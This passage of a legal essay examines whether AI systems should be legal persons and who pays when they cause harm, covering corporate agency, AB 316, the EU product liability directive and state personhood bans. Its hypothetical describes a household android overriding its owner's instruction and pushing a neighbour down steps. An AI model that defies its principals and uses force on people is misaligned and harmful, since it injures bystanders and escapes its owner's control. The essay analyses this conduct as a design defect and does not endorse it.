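Most of the company's three directors think the android is safe, and most think guests like it. If the company reasons from these two judgements, it will keep the android, though two of the directors would get rid of it. A company that wants to give consistent reasons for its decisions may therefore have to act on a conclusion that most of its directors reject. List and Pettit infer that we can't always learn a company's view by counting its directors' views.

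They also believe that holding only individuals responsible can leave too little responsibility for a disaster. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but prosecutors failed to convict the company of manslaughter because they could not prove any one senior manager guilty. If the company can be responsible in its own right, it can't escape responsibility by spreading the carelessness among its staff.

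Like a company, a machine might be an agent because it can reach conclusions that none of its makers holds. But the case for making companies legal persons also depends on what a court can do to them. A company has its own money, so it can pay its victims. Its shareholders lose money when a court fines it, and they can replace the directors. An android has no money unless somebody gives it some, and it has no members with a reason to change how it is run. If its maker has to provide the money, the maker pays for the harm, but only up to the amount it provided.

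### The objection that electronic persons would shield their makers

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed this objection in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accept that lawmakers could make robots legal persons, because legal personality is a useful fiction that the law can apply to almost anything. They ask whether it would serve the people whom the law already protects, and conclude that it would not. Their argument is roughly this:

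1. Lawmakers should create a new kind of legal person only if the benefits to existing people outweigh the costs, or if there is a strong moral reason to do so.
2. Makers and owners could use electronic persons to avoid liability, and victims would find it hard to hold the electronic persons themselves to account.
3. There is no strong moral reason to make robots legal persons.
4. So lawmakers should not do it.

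Something like this happened with the International Tin Council, which governments created to keep the price of tin stable. It ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors sued its member countries. The House of Lords ruled that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not have to pay its debts.

A defender of electronic persons could reply that a law could require each robot to carry generous insurance, or keep the maker liable alongside it. Either rule would protect victims. But most countries already require drivers to insure their cars without making the cars legal persons. And if the maker remains fully liable, it isn't clear what the robot's legal personality adds.

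The third premise depends on what machines are like. If an android could suffer, or had values that really were its own, there might be a strong moral reason to give it some rights. But that would be a reason to protect the android, not to let it pay damages in place of its maker. The title of Bryson's 2026 post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, shows that she still opposes the idea.

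### California's rule against blaming the machine

AI systems are currently property. *Operational Agency* explains that they have no legal duties and that nobody can hold them liable. If a company successfully blamed its machine, the victim would go unpaid. California has passed a law against one version of that defence.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. If a plaintiff claims that an AI system harmed them, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system can't argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill in October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026.

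This does not make anyone automatically liable. The injured person must still prove a ground for liability, such as a defective product or a lack of ordinary care. The defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether anyone else was at fault.

The exception for foreseeability leaves room for Matthias's argument about learning machines. A company may not claim in its defense that its android acted on its own, but it may argue that no careful company could have foreseen what the android did. The two arguments can rely on much the same evidence, and judges will have to tell them apart. The distinction is still worth making because a company that argues about foreseeability has to discuss its own precautions.

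### The European Union's rule on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly covers software. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

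So a manufacturer can't escape liability because a learning machine is unpredictable, the ground Matthias gives. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. Proving that a complicated machine was defective can be very hard, so in some cases courts may presume a defect when the victim can only show that one was likely.

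The directive required member states to bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. The original text set this start date one day later, which would have left products first sold on 9 December under neither directive. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this.

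### States that forbid AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, denying personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, the environment and inanimate objects. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars its courts, agencies and other government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person.

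Liebman reported only these two bans in his April 2026 article, although legislators in other states had introduced similar bills. North Dakota considered one in 2023, but its legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

Liebman thinks the bans conflict with the usual legal theory, under which almost anything can be a legal person if the law gives it rights or duties. The sponsor of Utah's ban said it limited personhood to human beings, yet companies in Utah are still legal persons. Linda Halsey, another legal scholar, argues that Idaho's ban also conflicts with the status of companies run by AI systems. An AI system that controlled a company could make contracts and spend money in the company's name without being a person itself.

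The bans make no practical difference to most victims, because a machine can't pay damages whether it is in Idaho, which has a ban, or in a state that has never considered the question.

### A household android in court

Suppose a woman in Sacramento owns a household android. Her neighbour comes to borrow her car, and she tells the android to give him the keys. His speech is slurred because he has just been to the dentist. The android concludes that he is drunk and refuses. When he reaches for the keys, it pushes him away, and he falls down the front steps and breaks his hip. His medical bills come to $40,000.

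The android pays nothing, because it is property and has no money. The neighbour would have to sue the maker, the owner or both.

The maker has to pay if the android's design was defective. A court in California can ask whether the android was as safe as an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. An android that pushes people down steps because it suspects they have been drinking would probably fail both tests, even if its engineers were careful. The defect is its readiness to use force on such poor evidence, though refusing to hand over the keys may have been sensible.

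The owner has to pay if she was careless. She would probably be liable if the android had shoved a postman before and she had done nothing about it, but she would probably owe nothing if it had always been gentle and she had followed the manual. Under AB 316, neither she nor the maker could defend themselves by arguing that the android had made its own decision.

Suppose the jury finds both of them liable and the neighbour 10% at fault for grabbing at the keys. He would recover $36,000 of his medical costs, and could collect all of it from either of them. If the android were an electronic person with a fund of $10,000, and its liability replaced theirs, he would recover $26,000 less.

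If the same thing happened in France with an android first sold in 2027, the neighbour could claim from the manufacturer under the rules on defective products, or usually from the importer if the manufacturer was outside the EU. He might also have a claim against the owner, even if she had been careful, because French courts hold the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it does without requiring fault. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, so an owner might argue that she is not the keeper of an android that refuses her orders. But under French law the owner of an animal is liable even after it has escaped, unlike the Roman who lost his bear, and a court might well treat an android the same way.

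### Whether the android's free will changes who pays

Neither the California rules nor the European ones depend on whether the android has free will. The neighbour has to show that the design was defective or the owner careless, whether or not the android passes List's test.

Free will might affect the question of what caused the injury. If a mechanic carelessly leaves a customer's car unlocked and a thief runs someone over with it, the mechanic may escape liability because the thief's free choice came between the carelessness and the injury. The android's maker could make the same argument about the android's choice to push the neighbour, and AB 316 does allow evidence about causation. A judge would probably see this as a reworded version of the defence that AB 316 forbids. Even with a human wrongdoer, the argument usually fails if the defendant should have guarded against the choice, and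 a company that sells strong machines with free will should expect them to make some bad choices.

An employee's free will doesn't protect the employer either. If the woman had employed a human carer who pushed the neighbour for the same reason while doing his job, she would normally have to pay damages, even if she had chosen and supervised him well. The neighbour could also sue the carer. The rule about employers does not cover machines, so a careful owner in California may be better off with an android than with a human carer. Legislators could extend the rule to androids without deciding whether an android can be at fault.
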